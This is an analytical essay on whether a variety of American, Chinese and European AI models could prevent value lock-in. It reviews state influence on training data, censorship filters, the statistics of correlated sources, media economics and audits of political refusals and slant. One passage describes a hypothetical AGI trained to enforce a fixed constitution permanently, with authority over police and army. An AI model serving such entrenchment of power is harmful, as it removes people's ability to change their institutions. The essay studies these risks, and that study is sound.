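# Do AI models from different countries protect against value lock-in?

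## The question and the terms it needs

People can now choose between American, Chinese and European AI models, and on some subjects the choice changes the answer they get. One such subject is what happened in Tiananmen Square in Beijing on June 4, 1989. ChatGPT, an assistant (a chat product built on a language model) from the American company OpenAI, gives roughly the account in a Western history book: the Chinese army sent tanks and troops against peaceful protesters and killed hundreds of them, perhaps thousands. The assistant from the Chinese company DeepSeek refused to discuss it when the German broadcaster DW tried. It did answer on Taiwan, with a statement that ended by promising that the rejuvenation of the Chinese nation "will inevitably be achieved". In October 2026 Qwen, a model from the Chinese conglomerate Alibaba, still did not acknowledge the Tiananmen killings or the violent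 suppression of the 2019 protests in Hong Kong, according to CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find*.

A student who asks only one assistant has no particular reason to doubt its answer, but one who asks both also learns that somebody behind one of the products does not want people discussing the subject. Putting the same question to several models and using their agreements and differences to judge the answers is called triangulation. Careful newspaper readers have long done something similar. It is much less clear that triangulation could keep any one company's or government's values from becoming permanent.

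### Value lock-in and its two forms

Value lock-in is a state in which one set of values, or the institutions that enforce it, becomes so stable that it lasts for a very long time. Definitions differ on the details. In 2020, the philosopher Toby Ord described key aspects of a civilization's future becoming "almost impossible to change". *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), written by Lukas Finnveden, C. Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman for the research organisation Forethought, avoids that wording because it depends on who has the ability to change what. For example, if a ruler could abolish a law tomorrow but never will, it is unclear whether the law counts as almost impossible to change.

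They define lock-in as a drop in uncertainty instead. A feature of the future locks in when its long-run shape goes from notably uncertain to having only a much smaller set of outcomes with any real chance. Global value lock-in happens when powerful actors, who might have ended up with many different values, all hold values from a much smaller set and are very unlikely to adopt any from outside it. They reserve the term for states that last at least millions of years. The philosopher William MacAskill, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), calls this the best definition he knows, but concedes that no sharp line separates lock-in from other cases where early events shape later ones.

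A standard of millions of years excludes even a century of one enforced orthodoxy, which would be a disaster for the people living under it. Evidence about chatbots in 2026 can therefore help us judge how a lock-in might start, but it is almost no help in judging whether it would last.

Lock-in can take two forms. In one, people's beliefs converge and then stop changing. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) describes how language models might cause this. A model learns beliefs from text that people wrote, and its answers reinforce those beliefs in readers. The readers then express them in new text, which later models learn from. According to the hypothesis, a population converges on false beliefs if this loop runs long enough. The paper's definition of lock-in is also less demanding than that of Finnveden and his co-authors, because a set of ideas, values or beliefs only has to reach "a dominant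 and persistent position".

In the other form, institutions backed by advanced AI enforce fixed values whether or not the public agrees with them. This form depends on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. In MacAskill's illustration, a single dominant power wants to fix a constitution permanently. The power trains an AGI to enforce it and gives the AGI authority over the police and the army. It also stores copies of the AGI in several places and reloads the original from time to time to check that the working versions have not drifted. Enforcement then no longer depends on human officials, who might change their minds or die and be replaced.

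### Where a model's politics come from

Political leanings can enter an assistant at three stages, and a government can act on each of them.

The first is pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the next word or piece of a word across a very large amount of text, much of it from the web. The model picks up the slant of the text along with the grammar. Waight, Yang and colleagues demonstrated this in *State media control influences large language models* (2026), using Llama 2, an American model whose original training data contained relatively little Chinese. They gave it extra pre-training on news articles that the Chinese government had scripted. After only 6,400 articles, the retrained model answered Chinese-language questions about China's government more favourably than the original almost 80% of the time. Unscripted articles from state-controlled media, on the same topics and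 from the same dates, had a weaker effect, so the subject matter alone does not explain the shift. Llama 2 is now small and old, and only the companies that develop commercial models can run the same test on them.

A government can influence pre-training by regulating developers, the companies and institutes that train models. China's State Administration for Market Regulation does this through *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), a national standard in force since November 2025. The standard directs developers to reject any data source in which more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", and to filter the remaining sources. It is unclear how strictly the authorities can enforce this.

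A government can also influence models by publishing a great deal. State media is usually free to read, and other sites copy it. In the Chinese part of one open training dataset, Waight and colleagues matched 1.64% of all documents to articles that the state had scripted or selected, about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Only 12% of the matches came from a known government or news site. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) puts the share of state media in web data as high as 17.8% for Uyghur. Published text reaches foreign developers too, so a government can influence models that its own laws don't cover.

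Post-training comes next. People rate the model's answers, or the developer writes rules and sample replies, and further training pushes the model towards the replies the developer prefers. Many of the model's refusals to answer come from this stage. The Chinese standard suggests training against a bank of risky test questions, and requires at least 90% of sampled outputs to be free of 31 listed risks. Under the standard, developers should also have the model answer every question unless it is obviously extreme or obviously meant to draw out illegal content.

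It is hard for outsiders to see what such training aims at. Axios' *Chinese AI models push pro-China views* (2026) reports that researchers at the China Media Project, a group that studies Chinese media, coaxed Alibaba's Qwen3 into describing its own rules. The model said it had to "follow specific guidelines" so that its answer to a question about China's international reputation would be positive. This is weak evidence on its own, because models can fluently invent accounts of their instructions.

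Post-training may also change models' stances less than people assume. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) compared the stances in training text with those of the resulting models on eight policy issues and found a correlation of 0.88. Most of the models already showed these stances before post-training and still showed them afterward. But eight issues is a small sample, and the team had post-training data for only one of its three model families.

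The third stage is a separate filter that a company can put around the model in the finished product. In *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026) sent 80 sensitive questions, in English and in simplified and traditional Chinese, to five Chinese assistants in March 2025 and intercepted the traffic between browser and server. They found blocking at three points: on the user's question, during web search, and on the reply. Sometimes the model had not refused, and a nearly complete answer had already reached the user's computer when the service replaced it with an error message. Chinese rules require public AI services to "uphold the core socialist values", and Ablove and colleagues argue that post-training alone is too unreliable to satisfy such a rule, so companies rely on older blocking methods.

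The American government can influence language models by setting conditions on the ones it buys. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), a memorandum from the White House budget office, instructs federal agencies to write the principles of truth-seeking and "ideological neutrality" into their contracts for language models. Agencies may ask a vendor about pre-training, post-training, filters and system prompts (standing instructions that the model receives along with the user's question). They may also ask about any change the vendor made to comply with a foreign government's rules. The memorandum covers only what the government buys, and it lapses after two years unless the budget office decides otherwise. A company that sells much the same model to the public might still adjust that model for so large a customer.

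### Open weights and company services

A filter on a product affects only the people who use that product. DeepSeek, Alibaba and other developers also release open-weight models. Anyone with enough computing power can download the trained parameters (the numbers that determine how the model responds) and run or retrain the model, and the developer cannot alter or filter copies that people have already downloaded. Closed models, such as the leading ones from OpenAI and Anthropic, run only through a service that the company controls, so the company can alter or filter them, or cut off a whole country.

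In January 2025 Fortune (2025) ran a small version of DeepSeek's R1 model on a laptop and got answers about the Tiananmen massacre and the suppression of the Uyghurs. The small version also gave information about China's president, Xi Jinping, which the online R1 did not, although it balked when asked whether Xi had done anything bad. The online version's filter may explain the difference, but the laptop was also running a different model from the website. DeepSeek had made its small versions by distillation, training existing Qwen and Llama models on R1's outputs.

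Outsiders can go further and retrain a model to change its politics. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026) describes how, in October 2026, the company Interpretic AI measured how often one Qwen model censored political answers in Chinese, then released a version without the censorship. The figures come from the company that publishes the altered model, and the article reports finding no independent replication by November 1. In *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (2026), a comparison for the testing company Vals AI, Anthony Ozerov found that some retrained Qwen models lean less towards Beijing, but that the original lean can still show through.

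Open weights can also hide the variety of models from the people it might help. Qwen has been downloaded more than 3 billion times, and CBS News reports that American companies including Airbnb and Uber use it. Their customers could be using a Chinese model without having chosen one.

### Five conditions and a separate question

For the variety of models to protect people against a lock-in of beliefs, five things have to be true together:

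1. The models differ. If American, Chinese and European assistants all give the same answer to a question about values, asking three of them is no better than asking one.
2. They do not share their errors. Two models can part ways over Tiananmen and still be wrong together elsewhere, having learned from the same web pages. Their agreement then looks like confirmation when it is only repetition.
3. People compare them. A foreign assistant that nobody opens does little good, except perhaps through journalists and researchers who compare on everyone else's behalf.
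4. Comparison changes what people believe. Someone who sees two conflicting answers may think again, or may just keep the one that suits them.
5. The variety lasts. Mergers, bans, export controls or a change of policy in one capital could each reduce it.

The student who asks both assistants about Tiananmen can hardly miss the disagreement, because the Chinese government wants silence about it and OpenAI does not. If both governments and both companies took a value for granted, the student would see no disagreement, and values of that kind are the most likely to become locked in without opposition.

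All five conditions concern what users come to believe, but lock-in may not depend on users' beliefs. Under MacAskill's AGI-enforced constitution, all five could hold and people could disagree freely with their rulers, yet have no way to change anything. Beliefs might still matter earlier, while voters, soldiers and engineers can refuse to help build such a system.

### The main views

Some writers who make relevant arguments are concerned with a related issue, such as national independence or access to technology, and do not discuss lock-in by name.

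One view is that a variety of AI models protects against value lock-in. Nathan Gardels, in *A Diverse World Of Sovereign AI Zones*, expects many regional systems to emerge instead of a "singular monosystem". He reports the AI entrepreneur Kai-Fu Lee's view that each zone will censor different things: criticism of the Party in China, sensitive speech on race and gender in the West, and blasphemy in the Islamic world. Ren Ito, co-founder of Sakana AI, argues in *AI sovereignty is about options, not ownership* (2026) that governments are harder to coerce if they can switch between several models.

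**The variety is shallow.** In support of this, Ceron and colleagues found that the separate bodies of pre-training text they examined contained very similar stances on the eight policy issues. They suggest that a developer's choice of data may make little political difference. The texts were mostly English, so the finding is limited evidence about Chinese models.

**It is real, but few people use it.** The Indian news agency IANS comes close to this position in *Chinese AI Models Distrusted Over Censorship* (2026). It reports that consumers and businesses around the world overwhelmingly prefer American models, and that DeepSeek's downloads fell from 171 million to 35 million. Download counts are a poor guide to how many people consult both American and Chinese models.

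**It is temporary.** Graham Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Beijing gives equal weight to openness and control and has not decided how to balance them, though he does not predict an end to Chinese open releases. *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo from Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance, treats it as an open question whether a few leading laboratories will pull away from everyone else or open models will stay competitive.

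The work of Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman and of MacAskill most naturally suggests that having AI models from different countries is irrelevant, because lock-in would come through power. They define global value lock-in only in terms of the values of powerful actors. If a few such actors come to control AGI-run institutions, what everyone else reads in their chatbots may matter very little.

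## Theory: what a second source of advice adds

The value of a second assistant depends on what the user wants from it. Someone who wants an estimate, such as how many jobs a tariff will eliminate, can average several answers so that their errors partly cancel, but this works badly when the models make similar errors. Someone who suspects that an assistant is leaving something out needs only one other assistant that includes it, even if the two are alike in almost everything else.

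### Averaging similar sources

Suppose that n assistants estimate the same number, and that each estimate is the truth plus an error. The errors average zero over many questions, and each has the same variance σ², which is the average squared error. Any two assistants' errors have a correlation of r, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. A user who averages the estimates ends up with an error equal to the sum of the n errors divided by n. The variance of that sum contains σ² once for each assistant and rσ² once for each ordered pair of assistants, of which there are n(n − 1). Dividing by n² gives:

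variance of the average = σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

Averaging m fully independent sources would give a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number of sources, meaning how many fully independent sources would be worth as much as the ones the user has:

effective number of sources = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Three models with a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to 3/1.4, or about 2.1, independent sources. At a correlation of 0.8 they are equivalent to 3/2.6, or about 1.15, so the user gains very little by consulting the second and third.

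Adding more models cannot raise the effective number above 1/r. Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by n gives 1 / (r + (1 − r)/n). As n grows, (1 − r)/n shrinks towards zero while r stays the same, so the effective number approaches 1/r.

| Models consulted | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.67 | 1.33 | 1.11 |
| 3 | 2.14 | 1.50 | 1.15 |
| 10 | 3.57 | 1.82 | 1.22 |
| Unlimited | 5 | 2 | 1.25 |

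Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, derived bounds on what dependent sources can add and found that they tend to be "remarkably low". *Odds Law* (2026) applies the same formula to voting and finds that, at a correlation of 0.1, even a thousand-member committee is equivalent to only about ten independent voters. Real models' errors are not independent. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that when two models both got a question wrong on one benchmark, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third expected by chance.

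So far the errors have averaged zero. Suppose instead that every assistant overestimates public support for a policy by 5 percentage points, on top of an independent random error of about 10 points. Averaging four assistants halves the random error to 5 points, and averaging a hundred cuts it to 1, but the estimate is still about 5 points too high. Averaging would likewise fail to remove a moral assumption that runs through most of the text on the web.

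The classic result for yes-or-no questions is the jury theorem, published by the French mathematician Condorcet in 1785. It assumes that every voter has the same probability of being right, above one half, and that voters are right or wrong independently of one another. A majority is then right more often than a single voter, and its accuracy approaches certainty as the group grows. If assistants were each right 70% of the time, a majority of three would be right 78% of the time, and a majority of eleven 92% of the time.

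Independence is hard to achieve. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that votes can be correlated even if no voter influences another, because voters share evidence, concepts and methods. Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that this is normal in courtrooms and many expert panels. Models that learned about an event from the same web pages are in a similar position to those jurors.

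A made-up example shows how much damage this can do. Suppose the shared text is sound on 90% of questions, where each model is right 80% of the time, and misleading on the other 10%, where each is right only 30% of the time. Suppose also that the models' errors are otherwise independent. A single model is then right on 75% of all questions, and a majority of three is right on about 83%. Adding more models cannot raise the majority's accuracy much past 90%, where it eventually settles, because a large enough group is almost always wrong on the misleading questions. On those questions, voting lowers accuracy from 30% with one model to about 22% with three. If the misleading questions are mostly political, polling more models would mainly improve a user's answers on other subjects.

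The jury theorem also requires a correct answer, and many people doubt that moral questions have one. The Stanford Encyclopedia says that a standard constructed by society would do, provided that it exists before the vote. The theorem can then apply to moral questions, but this offers little reassurance about value lock-in. If "correct" means whatever society already accepts, a panel of models can at best track current opinion, which is what might get locked in.

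### Catching an omission

Voting can also discard a correct answer that one of the models gave. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3% on a legal test, worse than the best single model's 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but it was difficult to know which one.

When models censor a subject, it can be much easier to tell which answer to trust. If four assistants refuse to discuss June 4, 1989 and a fifth gives dates, places and names, the refusals should not count as four votes that nothing happened. The user can see that the four refused and can look up the details the fifth gave. Two models that censor different subjects can therefore help each other's users even if they agree on every other question and the effective-number formula counts them as barely more than one source.

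How much they help depends on where their refusals fall. Suppose that on a set of sensitive questions, model A refuses 30% and model B refuses 10%. (These rates are invented.) If the refusals are independent, both models refuse 0.3 × 0.1 = 3% of the questions, and a user of both gets at least one answer to the other 97%. Independence is only one possibility, though:

| How the refusals overlap | Both refuse | At least one answers |
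|---|---|---|
| B refuses only questions that A also refuses | 10% | 90% |
| The refusals are independent | 3% | 97% |
| A and B never refuse the same question | 0% | 100% |

In the top row, a person who already uses B gains no answers by adding A, while a person who uses A goes from 70% to 90% by adding B. The bottom row shows the hopeful case for models from different countries, where each government forbids subjects that the other allows.

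With three or more models, the overlap between each pair doesn't determine how often all of them refuse the same question. Suppose the questions fall into four equal groups. In one arrangement, each of three models refuses a different one of the first three groups, and all three refuse the fourth. In a second arrangement, a different pair of models refuses each of the first three groups, and no model refuses the fourth. In both, every model refuses half of the questions, and any two models' refusals have a correlation of zero. But a user of all three gets no answer to a quarter of the questions in the first arrangement and always gets an answer in the second. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves the general result for wrong answers. Pairwise correlations do not determine how often all models fail together, and that rate limits any method of choosing among their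 answers.

A second model may not help when both models' training text has the same gap. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) studies how often k models all fail on the same case. If each model learns from its own independent data and fails with probability q, all of them fail with probability q to the power k, which shrinks very fast as k grows. If they share one dataset that contains no example of some rare group, every model can fail on that group, and retraining on the same data doesn't supply the missing information. Foreign models can therefore still answer questions that a filter or refusal rule blocks in one country, but they have no information about an event that a government has kept off the web altogether.

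The user must also know, or at least suspect, that there is a subject to ask about. A student who has never heard of the Tiananmen killings will not ask about them, so she never sees the refusal that would have made her curious. Broad questions help a little. If she asks two assistants for the main events of 1989 in China, one may include an event that the other omits. She must then be able to check it, because a detail that only one model gives could be invented. If the two models contradict each other, she knows that at least one is wrong but needs outside evidence to tell which.

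A second source of advice helps more with facts than with values. If one assistant's answer leaves out a massacre, another source can supply the names and dates. It's harder to notice that an assistant never mentions a moral position, and harder still to say which positions a complete answer should include.

### What economists learned from newspapers

The analysis so far has treated the models' slants as fixed, but companies choose the slant of the models they offer, and their rivals influence that choice. Economists have studied this influence in newspapers and television. Gentzkow and Shapiro (2008), in *Competition and Truth in the Market for News*, point out that the statistical benefit of combining sources is not by itself a reason to want more firms, because ten newspapers that reprint the same wire story add no information to it, and a single good newspaper can consult ten sources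 itself. The case for competition therefore depends on how it changes firms' incentives.

Gentzkow and Shapiro simplify a model of government-imposed bias by the economists Timothy Besley and Andrea Prat. Several firms hold the same damaging story, and the government offers to pay each of them for silence. Printing the story would bring in revenue R, and complete silence is worth V to the government. If all the other firms accept, the last one could print the story alone and earn all of R, so the government has to offer every firm at least R. With N firms, it can afford this only if V/N is at least R. If V is 100 and R is 30, the government can silence three firms for 90, but not four, which would cost 120.

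Something like this happened in 1971, when the Nixon administration got a court to stop the New York Times from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. The source, Daniel Ellsberg, offered the documents to three television networks, which all refused, and then to the Washington Post, which published stories based on them. The Post had an exclusive because the Times was barred from printing.

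The model depends on bribes, but governments can also threaten firms. Gentzkow and Shapiro note that a government never has to carry out a threat that works, so under some assumptions it can deter any number of firms. AI developers in China are closer to this position, since they face legal requirements, not offers of money. When bias is imposed this way, the number of independent jurisdictions matters more than the number of companies. A sixth Chinese assistant would add little to the first five, while a foreign one could add a lot, as long as its developer doesn't want something from Beijing, such as permission to sell there.

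The model also assumes that every consumer learns a story once a single firm prints it, because other outlets repeat it. This fits assistants poorly. An assistant answers one person privately, and rival assistants have no way to repeat the answer to the public, so the news spreads only if a user or a journalist passes it on. Gentzkow and Shapiro distinguish competition for customers from competition in information. Competition in information requires that two firms cover the same events and that at least some people learn the facts from both, so they reject the usual concentration index (the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of squared market shares) as a measure of it. When the New York Times seemed likely to hold back the Pentagon Papers, its executive editor threatened to print them in a tiny paper he owned, the Vineyard Gazette. A little-used open-weight model could matter in the same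 way, if somebody publicises what it contains.

Owners can also impose bias, and having sources with opposed interests helps against it. Gentzkow and Shapiro cite a result by Paul Milgrom and John Roberts: if in every situation at least one source would gain from people knowing the truth, then a person who hears all the sources will learn it. In the American Crédit Mobilier bribery scandal of the 1870s, Democratic papers printed facts about Republican congressmen that Republican papers left out. The Republican papers eventually reported them, presumably because they would have lost credibility by continuing to deny them. American and Chinese institutions have similar reasons to publicise each other's misdeeds, but neither has a reason to publicise something that embarrasses both.

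Competition has a different effect on bias that customers want. *The Market for News* (Mullainathan and Shleifer, 2005) models readers who dislike slanted reporting but also dislike news that contradicts their beliefs. Such readers prefer a newspaper that prints something between the facts and what they believe. For example, if the facts are at 0 on a scale of opinion, all readers believe 1, and they dislike slant and contradiction equally, a monopoly paper prints 0.5. Two competing papers also both print 0.5, and competition changes only the price.

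If readers' beliefs instead range evenly from −1 to 1, a monopoly paper chooses a slant of 0 to keep every reader. Two competing papers choose slants of −0.75 and 0.75, which are more extreme than even the most extreme reader would choose. They slant the news this far because readers are less likely to switch to a very different paper over a small price cut, which lets both papers charge more. The average reader, who buys one paper, gets more biased news than under a monopoly.

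A person who reads both newspapers is much better informed. Mullainathan and Shleifer assume that newspapers slant by leaving facts out, never by inventing them. Newspapers with opposite slants leave out opposite facts, so together they contain everything. If both slant the same way, the less slanted one already contains everything in the other. Mullainathan and Shleifer conclude that differences among readers do more for accuracy than competition does, and that readers should expect little accuracy on subjects where they all share a belief. This weakens the case for triangulation on widely held values, because a company that wants to please its customers has no reason to challenge those values.

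This account partly fits assistants. Users can prefer an agreeable one, and developers who train on people's ratings reward answers that people like. But a newspaper prints one edition for everybody, while an assistant can adjust its answer to the person asking. Two assistants that do this will slant the same way for the same user, who then hears his own opinion twice and takes it for confirmation. The cross-checking reader in Mullainathan and Shleifer's model benefits because the papers are written for other people. A slant that a government imposes on every user at least does not change to match the opinion of the user checking it. Assistants also invent things, and many are free, which weakens the price motive for moving to extremes.

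The effect of competition also depends on why people like agreement. If they simply enjoy it, Gentzkow and Shapiro expect competition to do little good, since a firm won't lose customers when its bias is exposed. If they take agreement as a sign of accuracy, competition helps, because a rival can embarrass the firm by showing that it was wrong. Gentzkow and Shapiro expect competition to limit outright falsehoods and major omissions. They are less sure about subtle spin, and answers about values leave plenty of room for it.

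### When everyone picks the best adviser

If one assistant is a little better than the rest, each user has a good reason to choose it. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, show how such choices can leave a group worse off. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own staff or an algorithm, which is more accurate but gives every firm that uses it the same ranking. The firms then hire in random order, each taking the candidate it ranks highest among those still available.

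If both firms use the algorithm, the one that chooses second gets the runner-up on the same list, whose errors have already affected the first choice. Under common assumptions about ranking errors, the top remaining candidate on an independent, equally accurate list would be better on average. A more accurate list also makes a firm more likely to take the best candidate, so part of its gain is its rival's loss. When the algorithm is only slightly more accurate than the staff, it can be best for one firm to use it and the other to rely on its own staff. When the algorithm's advantage is somewhat larger, each firm does best to use it whatever the other does. But if the advantage is only just large enough for that, both firms would hire better people on average if neither used it.

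The loss can be small. It is about 4% in one of their examples with three candidates, and in another with three firms, the average value of a hire drops only from 0.552 to 0.551. The loss disappears if the algorithm is much more accurate than the staff. Under one standard model of ranking errors, sharing a ranking has no effect, and under another, with 15 candidates, a firm can do better by using the same ranking as its rival. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a limit on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture seems to pose no grave risk to overall welfare in that market.

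Advice also avoids much of the problem that arises in hiring, because two firms cannot hire the same candidate but many users can learn the same fact. The comparison with hiring fits better where a society gains from different people trying out different ideas. Kleinberg and Raghavan suggest that decision-makers who share one evaluation miss good options that it ranks too low, and an unpopular moral view could be one of them. A second, slightly worse assistant that ranked the view higher might do little for the average user, but it would introduce the view to some people who could then argue for it.

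## Audits of political answers by country of origin

The first of the five conditions is that the models differ, and researchers check this with audits. They send a fixed list of questions to several models, usually in more than one language, and score the replies. Most audits repeat the questions or vary the wording, because a model can answer differently from one conversation to the next. Refusals are the easiest to score. Auditors also measure how long the answers are, whether they are accurate, and which side they favour. This slant is the hardest to score because it requires judgment. When there are tens of thousands of replies, auditors usually have another language model judge the slant, after comparing its judgments with those of human readers on a sample.

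### Refusals on Chinese politics

Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics. They drew the subjects from events the Chinese government had censored on social media, events in Human Rights Watch reports, and Chinese-language Wikipedia pages the government had blocked individually. They asked nearly all of the models each question in 100 separate conversations.

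When the questions were in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of them, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No American model refused more than 2.8%. The Chinese models' answers were also generally shorter, even after Pan and Xu excluded the refusals.

Some answers were wrong. About 22% of DeepSeek's replies contained none of the key facts, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models that Pan and Xu scored for accuracy. The rate for BaiChuan and ChatGLM, two other Chinese models, was about 8%. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for nuclear weapons technology. Another answered a question about internet censorship without mentioning the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign websites. Unlike a refusal, these answers don't show the user that something is missing.

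Instead of censorship, the gap might reflect Chinese developers' weaker technology, different customers or incomplete training text. In one of two tests of these explanations, Pan and Xu looked separately at 30 of the 145 questions, which covered less sensitive subjects that people in China can read about on the search engine Baidu. Weaker technology should also lead to worse answers on these questions, but the gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller on them.

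Pan and Xu also compared refusals in Chinese and English. If gaps in Chinese training text were the main cause, any model should refuse far more often in Chinese. All the models did refuse more often in Chinese, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between American and Chinese models. Pan and Xu conclude that government rules are probably an important cause, though they caution that this kind of comparison can't prove it.

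Since August 2023, Chinese rules have required a company to complete a security assessment and register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, before releasing a chatbot that could shape public opinion or mobilise people. In 2024, 238 services completed the process. The regulator can fine or shut down a company that breaks the rules. ChatGLM refused least among the Chinese models. The version tested predates the rules, which might explain its openness, but its development at a university might explain it equally well.

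*Exporting Ideologies via AI?* (Ito and Takaguchi, 2025) describes the pass marks in an early version (February 2024) of the technical requirements. A developer had to keep one bank of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and another of at least 500 that it should answer, and test the model on at least 300 from each. The model had to refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second, so a developer could not pass by making it refuse everything. The rules apply to any service offered to the public in China, including foreign services.

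### Newer models

The models Pan and Xu tested are old. Three of the four Chinese ones date from 2023, and the newest in the study are from 2025. Two audits from the second half of 2026 suggest that the pattern persists in most Chinese models, but not all.

*InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) asked models to write social media posts about 50 harmless facts, such as Finland joining NATO, and about 50 well-documented claims that reflect badly on China, such as the army's violent suppression of the Tiananmen protests. The table lists some of the models and the share of requests each fulfilled.

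| Model | Developer's country | Harmless claims | Claims critical of China |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | China | 96% | 18% |
| Kimi K3 | China | 88% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | China | 96% | 41% |
| GLM 5.2 | China | 99% | 92% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | United States | 95% | 77% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | United States | 98% | 90% |
| Claude Opus 5 | United States | 70% | 83% |
| Ministral 14B | France | 96% | 98% |

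Willingness to help fell less for GLM 5.2, a Chinese model, than for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Part of Kimi K3's drop came from a filter on its developer's service, which blocked 55 of the 200 prompts about China. All the prompts were in English. The test had no equivalent set of claims embarrassing to the United States or France, so it could not detect an American or French model protecting its own government.

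*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduced a cleaner way to separate political censorship from general caution. The study used requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and changed only the names of the cities and the government. The same request might mention Beijing and Shanghai, Washington and Atlanta, or two invented towns. Chinese models refused substantially more often when the setting was China and treated the American and invented settings about equally, a pattern that general caution about politics would not explain.

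Liu and colleagues also found that Chinese models were more likely to refuse requests to organise people than requests to express an opinion, even when the organisers wanted to support the government. Earlier research found that censors on Chinese social media similarly left up much harsh criticism but removed posts that might bring people together. The models were less selective, since they also refused some requests that involved only criticism.

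The same researchers' broader comparison was less conclusive. They gave four Chinese and four American models requests that a careful model might well refuse, such as help with rigging an election. The gap in refusals between the two groups was 18 percentage points wider on political requests than on other harmful ones. But eight models can be divided into two groups of four in only 70 ways, and about a quarter of those divisions produced a difference at least as large. Nearly all such audits have this problem, because they compare only a few developers even when they collect thousands of replies.

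On Chinese politics, adding an American assistant helps a DeepSeek user far more than adding DeepSeek helps a user of an American assistant, because their refusals overlap unevenly, as described in the previous section. The opposite might be true on subjects that are awkward for American companies, but these audits did not look for such subjects.

### Which side the models take

Models rarely refuse ordinary political requests, so users are more likely to get a slanted answer than a refusal. Lim and Röttger (2026), in *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, measured slant towards China and the United States. They took 30 issues about China from American news outlets and 30 about the United States from Chinese ones, and inserted each issue into 100 everyday writing requests, such as a letter to a boss or a report outline. Using three wordings of each issue and two languages, they gave each of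 four models 36,000 prompts. They used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to classify each reply as favourable, neutral or critical towards the issue.

Subtracting the percentage of critical replies from the percentage of favourable ones gives a rough score for each model:

| Model | US issues, in English | US issues, in Chinese | China issues, in English | China issues, in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
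| GPT-4o-mini (American) | +12 | +19 | −22 | +13 |
| Llama 3.3 (American) | +3 | +8 | −28 | −11 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (Chinese) | −6 | −14 | −18 | +23 |
| Qwen-3 (Chinese) | −6 | −16 | −14 | +28 |

Each country's models were more favourable to their own side. In both languages, the American models leaned towards the United States and the Chinese models leaned against it. American journalists had chosen the issues, which included the treatment of the Uyghurs and cyber-espionage, so the negative scores on China in English do not by themselves show bias. The differences between models are more informative, and in English they are modest. DeepSeek was critical in 34% of its English replies on China and GPT-4o-mini in 33%. In most conditions, about half or more of the replies were neutral.

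Overall, Lim and Röttger found that the language of the prompt affected slant slightly more than the model's origin did, whereas Pan and Xu found that origin mattered much more than language. They may disagree because they measured different things. Pan and Xu counted refusals on subjects that the Chinese government censors, and a refusal rule can apply in any language. Lim and Röttger scored the tone of essays and letters, which the models seldom refused to write, and tone may depend more on how people write about a subject in each language. For example, GPT-4o-mini's texts on Xi Jinping's approach to governing were mostly neutral in English but mostly supportive in Chinese.

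A bilingual person can therefore get answers with two different political slants from one American model. Someone who reads only English may get less variety from a Chinese model than its origin would suggest. Asking one model in two languages does little to protect against lock-in, because the same company controls both answers.

Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues covered more countries in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024). They asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures, in up to six languages. They then showed each description to the same model in a new conversation and asked what the writer probably thought of the person. They used this method rather than asking for opinions because models' answers to political questionnaires can change with the wording or the order of the options.

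American models answering in English rated Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists much more highly than Chinese models answering in Chinese did. The Chinese models gave higher ratings to many Chinese, Soviet, Russian and North Korean leaders. Russian models gave relatively high ratings to figures who favoured Russia or the Soviet Union, and Western models to those associated with equality, minority groups and human rights. Ratings by models from Arab countries differed most from those of the other models. Each model rated its own descriptions, so its slant could have affected both the descriptions and the ratings.

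Buyl and colleagues also found clear differences between companies in the same country. Gemini was more favourable than xAI's Grok to figures associated with progressive causes, while Grok was more favourable to those associated with national sovereignty. In China, Baidu's model leaned more towards China and Russia, and Alibaba's Qwen more towards the United States and Europe. The researchers suggest that the difference between the Chinese models arises because Baidu sells mainly to the Chinese market, while Alibaba has ambitions abroad.

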